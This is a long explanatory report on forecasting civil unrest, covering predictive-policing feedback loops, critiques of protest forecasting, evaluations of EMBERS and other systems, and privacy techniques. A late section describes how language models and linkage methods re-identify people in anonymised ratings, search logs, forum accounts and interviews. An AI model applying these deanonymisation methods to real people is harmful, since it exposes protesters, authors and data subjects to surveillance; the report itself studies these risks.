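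Technical privacy measures do not detect this kind of harm. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 13 experts considered how to measure what artificial records reveal about the real people whose data was used to create them. Eleven agreed that the measures should cover only people in the original dataset, and that objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework.

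### When a forecast creates its own evidence

Forecasts based on places can also distort the records from which they are made. The best-known evidence is a simulation in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group applied an algorithm published by the makers of PredPol to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Police had made 200 times more drug arrests in some districts than in others, according to Oakland North, although health surveys suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the algorithm would have led police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

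When the researchers then assumed that police would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the algorithm began to recommend those places more and more often. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) explains that this result does not depend on the group's estimates of drug use. Even if the records were representative at first, using the algorithm would make them unrepresentative.

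Suppose two districts have the same level of drug use, but police have recorded 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. The police run 100 patrols a month and make one arrest for every ten patrols. If they divide the patrols in proportion to past arrests, after a month they will have made six new arrests in the first district and four in the second. The totals become 66 and 44, which is still a 60:40 split, so the new data seem to confirm the forecast. If they instead send every patrol to the first district, the totals after six months are 120 and 40.

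In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved mathematically why the loop occurs. When police divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime and the true rates are equal, the split has no tendency to return to 50:50. When one district has even a slightly higher rate, its share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent, though this may take a very long time. If patrols in the first district make arrests at a rate 10 percent higher, the arrests recorded there must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the second district's total to the first's halves. If the rate is twice as high, fourfold growth is enough. The researchers also found that giving less weight to crimes police discover in the places they patrol most can remedy the problem.

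PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. It forecasts crimes such as car theft, which victims usually report. This is a reasonable answer to the Oakland study, which simulated patrols rather than observing real ones. But Ensign and colleagues found that reports from residents weaken the feedback without removing it when the model also learns from what patrols discover.

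This problem affects some forecasts of unrest more than others. A battle that kills 50 people will probably enter the records whether or not anyone forecast it. Police records of "disorder" depend much more on where officers are posted, so police who use a protest model trained on those records could keep returning to the same neighbourhoods. News reports fall in between, because editors may send more reporters to a region that forecasters call dangerous.

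### Treating protest as a risk

Some critics object to the purpose of forecasting protests. *Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) analysed 53 research papers on predicting civil unrest from social media and other online data, and 51 reports, websites, videos and similar material about forecasting products and their uses. The papers mostly treated protest as a danger to national security or a cost to business. Their funders included the US Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One paper suggested that forecasts could help the police "to completely stop such activity". Protesters' views were almost entirely absent.

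Companies also have an interest in such forecasts. Grill cites reports that Walmart used such technology to anticipate labour unrest, and that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain, used a heat map that scored its stores by their risk of unionisation. The scores drew on racial diversity, employee loyalty, calls to a tip line and safety violations. A company can compile all of these as figures for a whole store without naming any worker, but the score could still help it discourage staff there from forming a union. An Austrian company, Prewave, marketed its alerts about strikes and other disruptions as "shitstorm insurance".

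The EMBERS researchers, who forecast protests in Latin America, defended their work by arguing that a government warned of a protest could deal with the grievance first, sparing everyone the burden of the protest. Grill replies that people usually protest after authorities have heard and rejected their demands. Protest puts pressure on those authorities, so a forecast that helps them avoid that pressure takes power away from the protesters. A government could also find out what people think by asking them.

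Each account fits some protests. A ministry in the capital may not know that a town has had no water for a week, and a warning could lead it to send a repair crew. But it does not need a forecast to learn that a union wants higher wages. The EMBERS argument is therefore weakest for strikes and long-running campaigns, where advance notice mainly helps their opponents prepare.

Grill documents what researchers and companies said their systems were for, but he does not show that a forecast ever stopped a protest. He also excluded systems that use only news, although his objection to the systems' purpose would apply equally to them. He accepts that forecasts might have legitimate uses, such as uncovering human rights abuses or drawing attention to protests that a government is suppressing. He still calls for an end to this research and to its use by governments.

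Police can act on advance notice in several ways. Dencik and colleagues describe British police arresting some people before protests, setting up checkpoints that discouraged others from attending, and confining crowds to a small area. Their interviewees said that police monitor social media before demonstrations, and one mentioned "looking for reputational risks for the force". Police can use these tactics without a statistical forecast, but a forecast would give them more time to prepare.

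### Harm from publishing a forecast

Publishing a forecast can itself cause harm. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2025), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 forecasting experts from fields including supply chains, public health and humanitarian work. They report that when protests or migration are forecast, governments may suppress the protests or migration in advance. One interviewee saw a risk of "causing the thing you're predicting to happen", as when a ban on a small march brings out a larger and angrier crowd.

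Reactions to a forecast also make it harder to score. A correct forecast counts as a false alarm if it leads the police to prevent the protest, and a mistaken one counts as a success if it leads to heavy policing that provokes a riot. Chadefaux and Schincariol also warn that in conflicts, rebels may move to avoid detection and states may use more force to pre-empt unrest that a model predicts.

Rostami-Tabar and colleagues classify harms by whether the forecast was accurate and whether anyone intended the harm. An inaccurate forecast can send aid to the wrong town. An accurate one can be more dangerous if someone misuses it. For example, an agency might forecast where displaced families will gather so it can bring them food, and an armed group could use that forecast to attack them.

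They also suggest that these risks have attracted little attention because most forecasts concern totals and use less personal data, so regulators examine them less closely. The harm may also be spread over so many people that no one has much reason to complain.

The interviews show which harms experts worry about, but not how often those harms happen. Many of the examples are hypothetical, and the interviewees make or study forecasts. Protesters and refugees might have named different harms, or considered some of these more urgent.

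### The case for warning people

Supporters reply that the same forecasts can save lives. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) notes that 2022 was the deadliest year of armed conflict since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and links this to failures to anticipate conflict. Earlier warning could give mediators more time to bring the parties together before either side has deaths to avenge. Aid agencies could move food before fighting closes the roads, and peacekeepers could patrol the villages most at risk. *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting* (Hegre, Metternich and colleagues, 2017) argues that peace researchers need to forecast to be useful to policymakers.

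This is a good reply to anyone who would ban all such forecasting. Keeping a forecast secret, or never making it, also harms people, though they are harder to identify than a protester the police arrest in advance. A fair assessment has to compare what happens with the forecast to what would have happened without it.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. In January 1994 the commander of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda cabled New York that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsi. UN headquarters refused the commander permission to seize weapons. A statistical forecast would have added little to that cable. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* (Pauwels, 2020) says that parts of the UN system already suffer from "sensory overload" and need to close the gap between warning and response. More forecasts could widen that gap if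 nobody has the staff to read them or the authority to act.

Pauwels also warns that tools designed for protection can serve other ends. Software that analyses crowds can help track an epidemic, but a government can also use it to watch a protest. A map of expected unrest carries the same risk, and a mediator's good use of it would not justify giving it to the police.

### Safeguards for different recipients

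Rostami-Tabar and colleagues derive ten safeguards from their interviews. Some make sense whoever receives the forecast, such as stating its uncertainty, comparing it with a simple baseline and checking it for bias. Others depend on the recipient, such as limits on who may see the forecast, how much detail it gives and what recipients may do with it. The table applies the second kind to some likely cases.

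| Recipient and purpose | Detail needed | Main danger | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid agency storing food | Region, month and range of numbers | Armed groups learn where displaced people will gather | Restricted access and no exact locations |
| Mediator planning talks | Region and reasons for the warning | A government treats the group concerned as an enemy | Confidential briefing |
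| Police preparing for a march | Date, route and likely crowd size | Bans, searches and arrests in advance | A rule that a forecast alone never justifies coercion, with outside review |
| Employer expecting a strike | Date and likely disruption | Pressure on union members | A ban on scoring workplaces for union activity |
| General public | Broad level of risk by region | Panic or official suppression | Less detail or delayed publication |

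Restricting access is the most obvious of these safeguards, but it can fail in the most dangerous cases. In many wars the government is one of the parties, and an aid agency may need its permission to work in the country. If the government demands to see the forecasts, the agency may have to choose between handing them over and leaving. Removing detail is more reliable, because nobody can leak an exact location that the forecaster never calculated. An aid agency also loses little without that detail if its nearest warehouse serves a whole province.

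Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether the forecasts are accurate. An agency can reduce this problem by lodging each forecast with an independent auditor when it is made, then publishing it once the forecast period is over. Outsiders could then check its accuracy without the agency giving anyone a target list. But residents who needed the warning would get it too late, so a forecaster who expects an attack on civilians may have good reason to publish immediately.

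Limits on how forecasts are used need legal force, because a police force that receives a forecast to plan ambulance access can easily reuse it to decide whom to search, and a written request not to do so won't prevent this. Legislators could require a separate legal basis for coercive uses, even where no personal data are involved. Grill reports that a leaked draft of the EU's AI law listed predicting "events of social unrest" as a high-risk use, which would have brought strict duties of transparency and accountability. The European Commission's official 2021 proposal left this use out.

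## Whether data about individuals improve the forecasts

To find out whether limits on personal data make forecasts worse, a ministry could forecast the same events with and without records about individuals. Few researchers have made this comparison. Most have published the score of a system that used every source they could get, which shows how well the whole system worked but not how much the personal data contributed.

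### What a fair test requires

A fair test compares a forecast that uses data about individuals with one that doesn't, and keeps everything else the same. Both forecasts have to cover the same events, places and time horizon, and researchers have to score them in the same way. Researchers also need a baseline forecast made from past events.

Researchers should fix the warning threshold before they see the outcomes, because a threshold chosen afterwards makes the model look better than it is. They should also compare precision at the same recall. Otherwise a model may look more precise only because it issues fewer warnings.

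Testing a system with and without social media doesn't isolate the value of individual records, because social media can also enter a model as totals. A better test would compare a model that uses only past events, one that adds a daily count of posts about protests, and one that instead adds records of who repeated whose call to march. The difference in accuracy between the last two would measure the loss from using the count instead of the records, which the information inequality does not give.

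Small gains also take a long time to detect. When Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti added news to their seasonal model of Bolivian roadblocks, their one-day-ahead forecasts improved by an average of about 15 percent of the standard deviation of the daily differences in squared error. A gain of that size needs about 170 days of forecasts to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. A gain a third as large would need more than 1,500 days.

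### EMBERS

EMBERS, which forecast protests in Latin America, had one of the most demanding tests of any forecasting system that used social media. IARPA paid for EMBERS, and from November 2012 the system emailed the agency forecasts for ten countries before the events happened. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, listed the protests that newspapers reported and scored the forecasts against that list. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system produced about 40 warnings a day, each with a date, a city, a reason for the protest, the group likely to take part and a probability.

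The system collected tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and figures on the use of Tor, a network that hides internet users' identities. It then identified the language and names in each text, turned words such as "tomorrow" into dates and worked out which place the text was about. Only about 5 percent of tweets carried coordinates, so for the rest the system used the location in the author's profile or places named in the tweet.

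The results went to five models. To find announcements of protests, the planned-protest model searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in several languages and kept a message only if the same sentence mentioned a future date. A tweet also needed at least 20 retweets. Facebook event pages were especially useful because they often gave the date, the place and the kind of people invited. A final stage removed duplicate warnings, filled in missing details and dropped warnings that seemed likely to score badly.

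MITRE's quality score gave up to one point each for the date, place, reason and group. These are the average scores for one month in all ten countries.

| Model | What it looked for | Data | Quality (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | Announcements with a future date | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook | 2.76 |
| Volume | Changes in counts of protest-related words and other indicators | Tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates, Tor, event data | 2.88 |
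| Query expansion | New words appearing alongside "protest" | Tweets | 2.97 |
| Cascades | A topic spreading from users to their followers | Tweets and links between users | 3.00 |
| Baseline | Combinations of place, group, reason and weekday that had recurred | Past protests | 3.00 |
| All combined | | | 3.11 |

No model that used tweets beat past events on this measure, and combining everything added only 0.11. The cascades model is the most interesting for the dispute over personal data because it required data on who followed or mentioned whom. *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) explains the model's assumption that a large enough cascade of posts precedes or accompanies a protest. That month the model issued warnings only for Argentina, where it scored lower than past events (3.13 against 3.33), and Venezuela, where it scored higher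 (2.93 against 2.77).

However, the quality score covers only warnings that matched a protest, so it does not show how many protests a model missed. The baseline repeated only combinations that had occurred at least twice in three months, and two thirds of combinations occurred once, so it must have missed many protests that were new in some way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared EMBERS with a different model based on recent protest rates. EMBERS scored almost 0.5 higher in months of major unrest, such as June 2013, but about the same in ordinary months. So the extra sources seem to have helped most when recent protests were a poor predictor of what came next.

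The matching rules were generous. Under the looser version, a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the forecast date, although each protest could match only one warning. MITRE's list contains 4,454 protests in Mexico over 669 days, or almost seven a day, so a warning for Mexico would nearly always have had a protest within that window. A warning could count even if EMBERS issued it after the protest, as long as no newspaper had reported the protest yet.

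Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016) report in *EMBERS at 4 years* that by its third year the system had a precision of 87 percent and a recall of 79 percent, and that its forecasts came an average of almost ten days before newspaper reports. They also measured the effect of removing some of the system's sources.

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
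| News and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |
| Social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |

Without social media, EMBERS caught a third fewer protests, which is the project's best evidence that social media helped. The remaining warnings were more precise and came earlier on average. If tweets mostly produced short-notice warnings, removing them could have raised the average lead time without any individual warning coming earlier.

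The test did not hold recall constant, so it cannot show whether EMBERS with social media was better at a given level of precision. The system's final stage could already raise precision and lower recall by suppressing doubtful warnings. The figures must also come from a different setting or period from the headline results, because precision can rise by 79 percent only if it starts below 56 percent.

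EMBERS missed the start of the June 2013 protests in Brazil, which began over a rise in bus fares, but forecast the later surge. About 68 percent of its alerts came from the planned-protest model, which looked for announcements of protests in social media and the press. After the developers changed the software that recognised dates, it handled Portuguese badly, and EMBERS failed to forecast the surge in Brazilian protests in March 2015. EMBERS also missed the scale of a protest in Mexico on 1 December 2014, possibly because people had written the date as "#1Dmx".

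Organisers who want a crowd have to tell people where and when to come. A forecaster can use that announcement without knowing who wrote it, and could probably store the date, place, cause and number of retweets and delete the account name with little loss of accuracy. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti cite a study by Weber and colleagues that is consistent with this. In Egyptian tweets from the Arab Spring, a rise in posts explicitly anticipating protests helped to predict them, but the general volume of political activity did not.

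### Predicting whether there will be a protest tomorrow

Members of the EMBERS team also tested the volume model separately. In *Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting*, Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues used it to predict whether each of six Latin American countries would have a large, nationwide protest the next day. They started with 2,988 inputs, most of them daily counts of 962 keywords in tweets, news and blogs, and used a regression method that kept only the most useful. The baseline predicted a protest whenever there had been one the day before.

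The researchers scored the forecasts using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The full model did better than the baseline in five of the six countries, with a higher average score or more consistent results. But the researchers chose the warning threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test days themselves, which a real forecaster could not do.

An even simpler baseline shows how little the high scores mean. Predicting a protest every day gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of days with a protest. The table shows the approximate F1 score for this baseline, based on the average number of protests in each 30-day test and assuming that no two fall on the same day.

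| Country | Days with a protest | F1, always predicting a protest | F1, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 43% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Brazil | 79% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Colombia | 47% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mexico | 74% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Paraguay | 57% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Venezuela | 70% | 0.82 | 0.83 |

In three of the countries, the model performed almost the same as a forecaster with no data who predicts a protest every day. It could hardly have done worse, because the researchers could choose the threshold, and a threshold of zero gives that same forecast. The gains in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia are larger, but some of them may come from choosing the threshold once the results were known.

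The same group, Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues, then removed one kind of source at a time in *Multi-source models for civil unrest forecasting* (2016). They found social media and news more informative than the other sources, including databases of political events, though social media also made the model's performance more variable. Because the inputs were daily counts, the result supports using totals from social media but does not show that a model needs data on individual accounts.

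### Kallus's forecasts from news and Twitter

*Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (Kallus, 2014) used a larger collection of text, consisting of mentions of protests from more than 300,000 sources in seven languages. The web-monitoring company Recorded Future supplied the data. Its software recorded who was involved, how violent the language was and when each protest was supposed to happen, so a tweet on Wednesday about a march on Sunday counted towards Sunday.

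Kallus tried to predict unusually large protests in 18 countries, defining a protest's size by the amount of news coverage it received that day. For each country, the model used the last ten days of protest coverage, how violent the language of that coverage was, and the number of news reports and tweets that mentioned a protest taking place in the next three days. Kallus trained the model, a random forest, on data up to 5 March 2013 and tested it on the following four months.

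He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of protest periods and the share of quiet periods that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50 percent. His model scored 72.4 percent, and a baseline that predicted the current state would continue scored 60.4 percent.

About 6 percent of three-day periods counted as having a significant protest, so 1,000 periods would include 60 with a protest. Kallus's model would catch 45 of them and raise 288 false alarms, a precision of about 14 percent. The baseline would catch 16 and raise 59 false alarms, a precision of about 22 percent. Kallus's model was thus much better for someone who wanted to miss few protests, but worse for someone who could respond to only a few warnings.

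A separate model for 37 cities reached 85.2 percent, but Kallus gives no baseline for it. Cairo had 40 percent of the significant protests in the test period. If the 6 percent rate held there too, predicting a protest in Cairo every day and none elsewhere would have scored about 70 percent.

Kallus says tweets about future dates were particularly informative. For example, on 5 June 2013, people on Twitter were calling for a protest in Beirut against Hezbollah on 9 June. The only early press report he mentions appeared in an Algerian outlet the day before the protest. But he did not test the model without Twitter, so his scores do not show how much Twitter improved the forecasts beyond what news alone could provide. One of his main successes, the Egyptian protests of 30 June 2013, fell on the anniversary of President Morsi's inauguration, and the US secretary of state had publicly called for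 them to be peaceful.

### Newer studies and the loss of access

EMBERS and Kallus's model were built when outsiders could collect tweets in bulk. DataSift, which supplied tweets to EMBERS, lost the right to resell them in 2015. Facebook restricted access to event pages in 2018, Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let some researchers see public data, but only to study risks that the platforms may create. Nobody appears to have measured how this loss of access affected forecasts of unrest.

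Some researchers still use social media, as in *Forecasting Civil Unrest in South Africa Using Social Media Data* (2025). Others use newspapers instead. *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (2025) looks for announced protests, much as EMBERS did, but in articles from early 2017 on the websites of four Indian newspapers. It also extracts the names of people and organisations, so it still uses personal data.

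The Bolivian roadblock study of 2026 also used no social media, and it comes closer to a fair test than most of the earlier work. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti compared models with and without news on the same days, at seven horizons. News alone was almost useless, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.51, but adding it to the seasonal model improved that model's Brier score at every horizon.

A standard time-series model that used only the dates of past roadblocks ranked days by risk better than the model with news one day ahead, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.677. Their Brier scores were almost the same (0.223 against 0.220). The time-series model's probabilities became less reliable further ahead, and from the third day a version of the news model had a significantly better Brier score. Even a week ahead, the time-series model still ranked days better, with an AUC of 0.606 against 0.578. A haulage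 firm choosing its safest day to travel would do better with the time-series model, while a firm weighing the cost of a delay would do better with the news model because it needs reliable probabilities.

Social media may be hardest to replace where the government controls the press. Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) point out in *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* that posts become public within seconds and often get round censorship. Neither the Indian nor the Bolivian study covers such a country.

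### Predicting individual lives

If detailed personal records were very informative, they should at least help to predict what happens to the people they describe. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and collected almost 13,000 variables per family by the time the child was nine. In the challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced.

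Each team received the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest. The organisers scored the predictions for families whose outcomes they had kept secret. They used *R*², which measures how much smaller a model's squared error is, as a proportion, than the squared error from guessing the average for everyone. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11 percent, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

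The organisers' benchmark used just four variables: the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly more accurate. The teams also tended to make similar mistakes about the same families, which suggests that the data lacked the necessary information and that a better algorithm would not have helped.

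This was an unusually fair test, but it compared a lot of personal data with a little, since even the benchmark used four facts about each family. The teams also had only about 2,000 families to learn from, far fewer than the number of variables. A state with records on millions of people might be able to use those variables to make better forecasts. But it would be harder to argue from this result that ten more facts about each resident will reveal who is going to riot.

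### Simulated people

Language models offer another way to use detailed personal data. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

On a long-running US survey of social attitudes, participants matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time, and simulations based on two-hour interviews with them matched their answers about 69 percent of the time. The headline result of 85 percent is the second figure divided by the first, to account for people's inconsistency. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and political views, reached about 71 percent on the same scale. The interviews therefore made a real difference to predictions about attitudes,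 but they gave no clear advantage in economic games, where participants decided how to divide or invest money.

Later work was less encouraging. In *Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues simulated people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then compared the simulated answers with the people's own in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. The detailed data helped to predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer or of the group's average, which matters more for most unrest forecasts.

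Predicting one person's answers is also a different task from predicting a crowd. If each of 10,000 residents independently has a 3 percent chance of joining a march, the expected turnout is 300, with a standard deviation of about 17. Knowing each resident's intentions perfectly would remove that small error. But if a video of police violence doubles everyone's chance of going, turnout rises to about 600, and a forecaster who interviewed everyone the day before will be wrong by about 300.

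The best argument that data about individuals improve forecasts comes from a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. In one example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots. The average threshold has barely changed, so a forecaster who had only totals could not have told the two crowds apart.

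In Granovetter's model, data about individuals could improve forecasts only if they were almost perfect. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. An analyst who estimated every threshold to within two or three people still could not say whether one person or 100 would riot. The model therefore shows why forecasts from aggregate data can fail, but it gives little reason to expect surveillance to succeed.

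### Lists of people and maps of places

Police forces have tried forecasting with and without data about individuals, though the results may not be directly comparable. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND evaluated the 2013 version of Chicago's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subject List, by comparing the 426 people it named with similar people who were not on it.

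Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but listed people were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings. Their study therefore measured how police used the list more than how accurate it was.

Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago over the following year, three were on the list, so it missed more than 99 percent of the victims. The list did contain some information about risk, since a listed person's risk was about 0.7 percent, almost 50 times the average for the city's 2.7 million residents. A comparison with other young men from the same neighbourhoods would be more useful, because age, sex and address already account for much of the difference in risk.

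Geolitica, formerly PredPol, forecast crime by place. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a US news organisation, checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes reported to the police in 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a square 500 feet wide and a police shift. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5 percent, matched a reported crime. A police captain said the department had hardly used the software, so patrols probably did not prevent many of the predicted crimes.

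The rate is very low, but the audit did not compare it with chance. A city of six square miles, about the size of Plainfield, has around 670 such squares. Two shifts a day make about 490,000 combinations of square and shift in a year. If police recorded 500 relevant crimes, random predictions would be right about 0.1 percent of the time, and Geolitica would have done about four times better than that. Its predictions would still have been useless to officers, who would have had to sit through 250 quiet shifts for each crime.

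Chicago's 0.7 percent and Plainfield's 0.4 percent do not show that lists of people work better than maps, because Chicago's figure covers a year in a person's life, Plainfield's covers a few hours in a small area, and the crimes differ. George Mohler and colleagues, several of whom had a financial interest in PredPol, ran a more useful trial in Los Angeles and Kent, published in 2015. Their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did with their own maps and intelligence. The analysts did worse even though they could draw on what they knew about local offenders, but the trial compared people with software as well as one kind of data with another.

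Matthew Gerber's 2014 study of Chicago came closer to isolating the effect of the data. He compared forecasts of where crimes would happen the next day based on past crimes alone with forecasts that also used the topics people were tweeting about in each neighbourhood. Adding the tweets improved the forecasts for 19 of 25 types of crime. The forecasts used only a summary of the posts for each area.

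### The comparisons side by side

No published study of unrest appears to meet the full standard, which requires testing past events, totals and individual records separately on the same protests. There also seems to be no fair public test of whether private messages, phone records or bank data improve forecasts of riots, migration or new wars. Intelligence agencies may have run such tests in secret.

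| Study | Target and horizon | Inputs compared | Result | Fair test of individual data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muthiah and colleagues | Protests in Latin America, days ahead | All sources, with and without social media | Without it, precision up 79%, recall down 33% | Partly; recall not held equal |
| Korkmaz and colleagues | Nationwide protests, next day | Social media, news and other data against yesterday's events | F1 of 0.68 to 0.95; better in five of six countries | No; threshold chosen on test days |
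| Kallus | Large protests, next three days | News and Twitter against today's situation | Balanced accuracy 72.4% against 60.4% | No; Twitter never removed |
| Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti | Roadblocks, next day | Seasonal model with and without news | Brier score 0.220 against 0.247 | No; fair test of news only |
| Salganik and colleagues | Outcomes at age 15, six years ahead | Thousands of variables against four | *R*² of about 0.2 at best, slightly above the benchmark | Fair, but both sides used personal data |
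| Park and colleagues | One person's survey answers, no future event | Interviews against demographics | 85% against 71% of people's own consistency | Fair for answers, not for crowds |
| Saunders and colleagues | Shootings, about a year | Listed people against similar people | No difference in victims, more arrests | No; tested the list's effects |
| Sankin and Mattu | Crime in a small square, one shift | None | Under 0.5% of predictions correct | No; no baseline |
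| Mohler and colleagues | Crime by area, daily | Algorithm against police analysts | 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime predicted | No; methods differed too |
| Gerber | Crime by area, next day | Past crimes with and without tweets | Better for 19 of 25 crime types | Fair for area summaries, not for individual records |

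## What privacy techniques protect and what accuracy they cost

Even if records about individuals improve a forecast of unrest, forecasters may not need to see them. A phone company could keep the original records and release a protected version, such as records without names, totals with random noise, or artificial data. In Timmermans and Lindelauf's diagram of privacy and performance, these techniques lie between the two extremes. Researchers have measured how much some of them reduce accuracy.

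All of these techniques start with someone collecting data about individuals, which counts as processing personal data and needs a lawful basis. They protect only the data the company releases. A hacker could still steal the original records, and a security service could demand them.

### Why removing names fails

The simplest protection is to delete names or replace them with codes. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how little protection this gives by finding the record of the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset without names. She used the public voter register to match his date of birth, sex and postcode. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues call this a linkage attack in their review *Anonymization* (2024). The attack works when a record contains enough detail to be unique and the attacker knows some of that detail from elsewhere.

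Even film ratings can identify a person. Netflix published its subscribers' ratings, without their names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could link such ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method measured how similar two lists of ratings were, allowed for small errors, and gave more weight to obscure films because few people have rated them.

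Language models can now re-identify people in anonymised data without a purpose-built algorithm. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models the records of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and a few ratings from one of them. They changed about half of those ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 99 percent of the time. With two, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5 and 56 to 60 percent for the 2008 method. The researchers also gave a model with web access 40 search histories from logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and it identified ten of the people. They had picked histories that looked revealing, so the typical risk is lower.

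Records of movement are also distinctive. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. So a police officer who saw someone at two demonstrations and knows roughly where they live and work could probably find their record and see where else they had been.

### Recognising anonymous authors

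Until recently, identifying the person behind an anonymous account from its posts could take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the work. A language model summarised what each account on the technology forum Hacker News revealed about its owner, such as jobs, places and interests. Software then found the 100 accounts most similar to a given LinkedIn profile, and other models chose the best match and checked it. From about 89,000 accounts, the system found the right one for 45.1 percent of the profiles, and 99 percent of the matches it gave were correct. A version of the Netflix method found the right account for 0.1 percent of the profiles at the same 99 percent precision.

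These results probably overstate the risk to careful users. The people in the test had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts, and the researchers removed the links. Every profile also had a matching account, whereas a real investigator often wouldn't know whether one existed.

Researchers have also identified people who were promised some anonymity. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 verified matches among the 1,250 interviews (3.4 percent), but the dataset contains no real names to check them against.

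The newest models can sometimes identify who wrote a text without searching. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single texts, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, and which accounts posted 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared language models with researchers at choosing who wrote an anonymised paper from several candidates. The models were right 42 percent of the time and the researchers 11 percent.

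A model's success at identifying who wrote a text depends on how much of that person's writing it saw in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it had classed as unfamiliar. In an archive of protest posts, the easiest people to identify are therefore those who write a lot in public, such as organisers and activists. Deleting their account names protects them very little unless the forecaster also deletes the text of their posts.

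### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in response to her own attack. The publisher decides which details an attacker might know and makes them vaguer until each record shares them with at least *k* − 1 others. A date of birth might become an age range, and a street might become a district.

Suppose a phone company releases records with *k* = 5, and one group consists of five men in their twenties from the same district. All five were at a banned demonstration. A police officer knows that Karim is 24, lives in that district and is in the data. The officer cannot tell which record is Karim's but still learns that he was there, because everyone in his group was.

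The publisher also has to guess what an attacker knows. If the officer knows one more fact about Karim, such as his phone model, Karim's record may be unique again. Releases that are safe individually can also identify someone when combined. If one release narrows Karim to a group of five people and another narrows him to a different group of five, he may be the only person in both groups.

The method also makes detailed data much less useful. Gadotti and colleagues cite work by Charu Aggarwal showing that this happens even with *k* = 2 once the data contain 10 to 15 details that an attacker might know. A month of phone locations contains far more such details.

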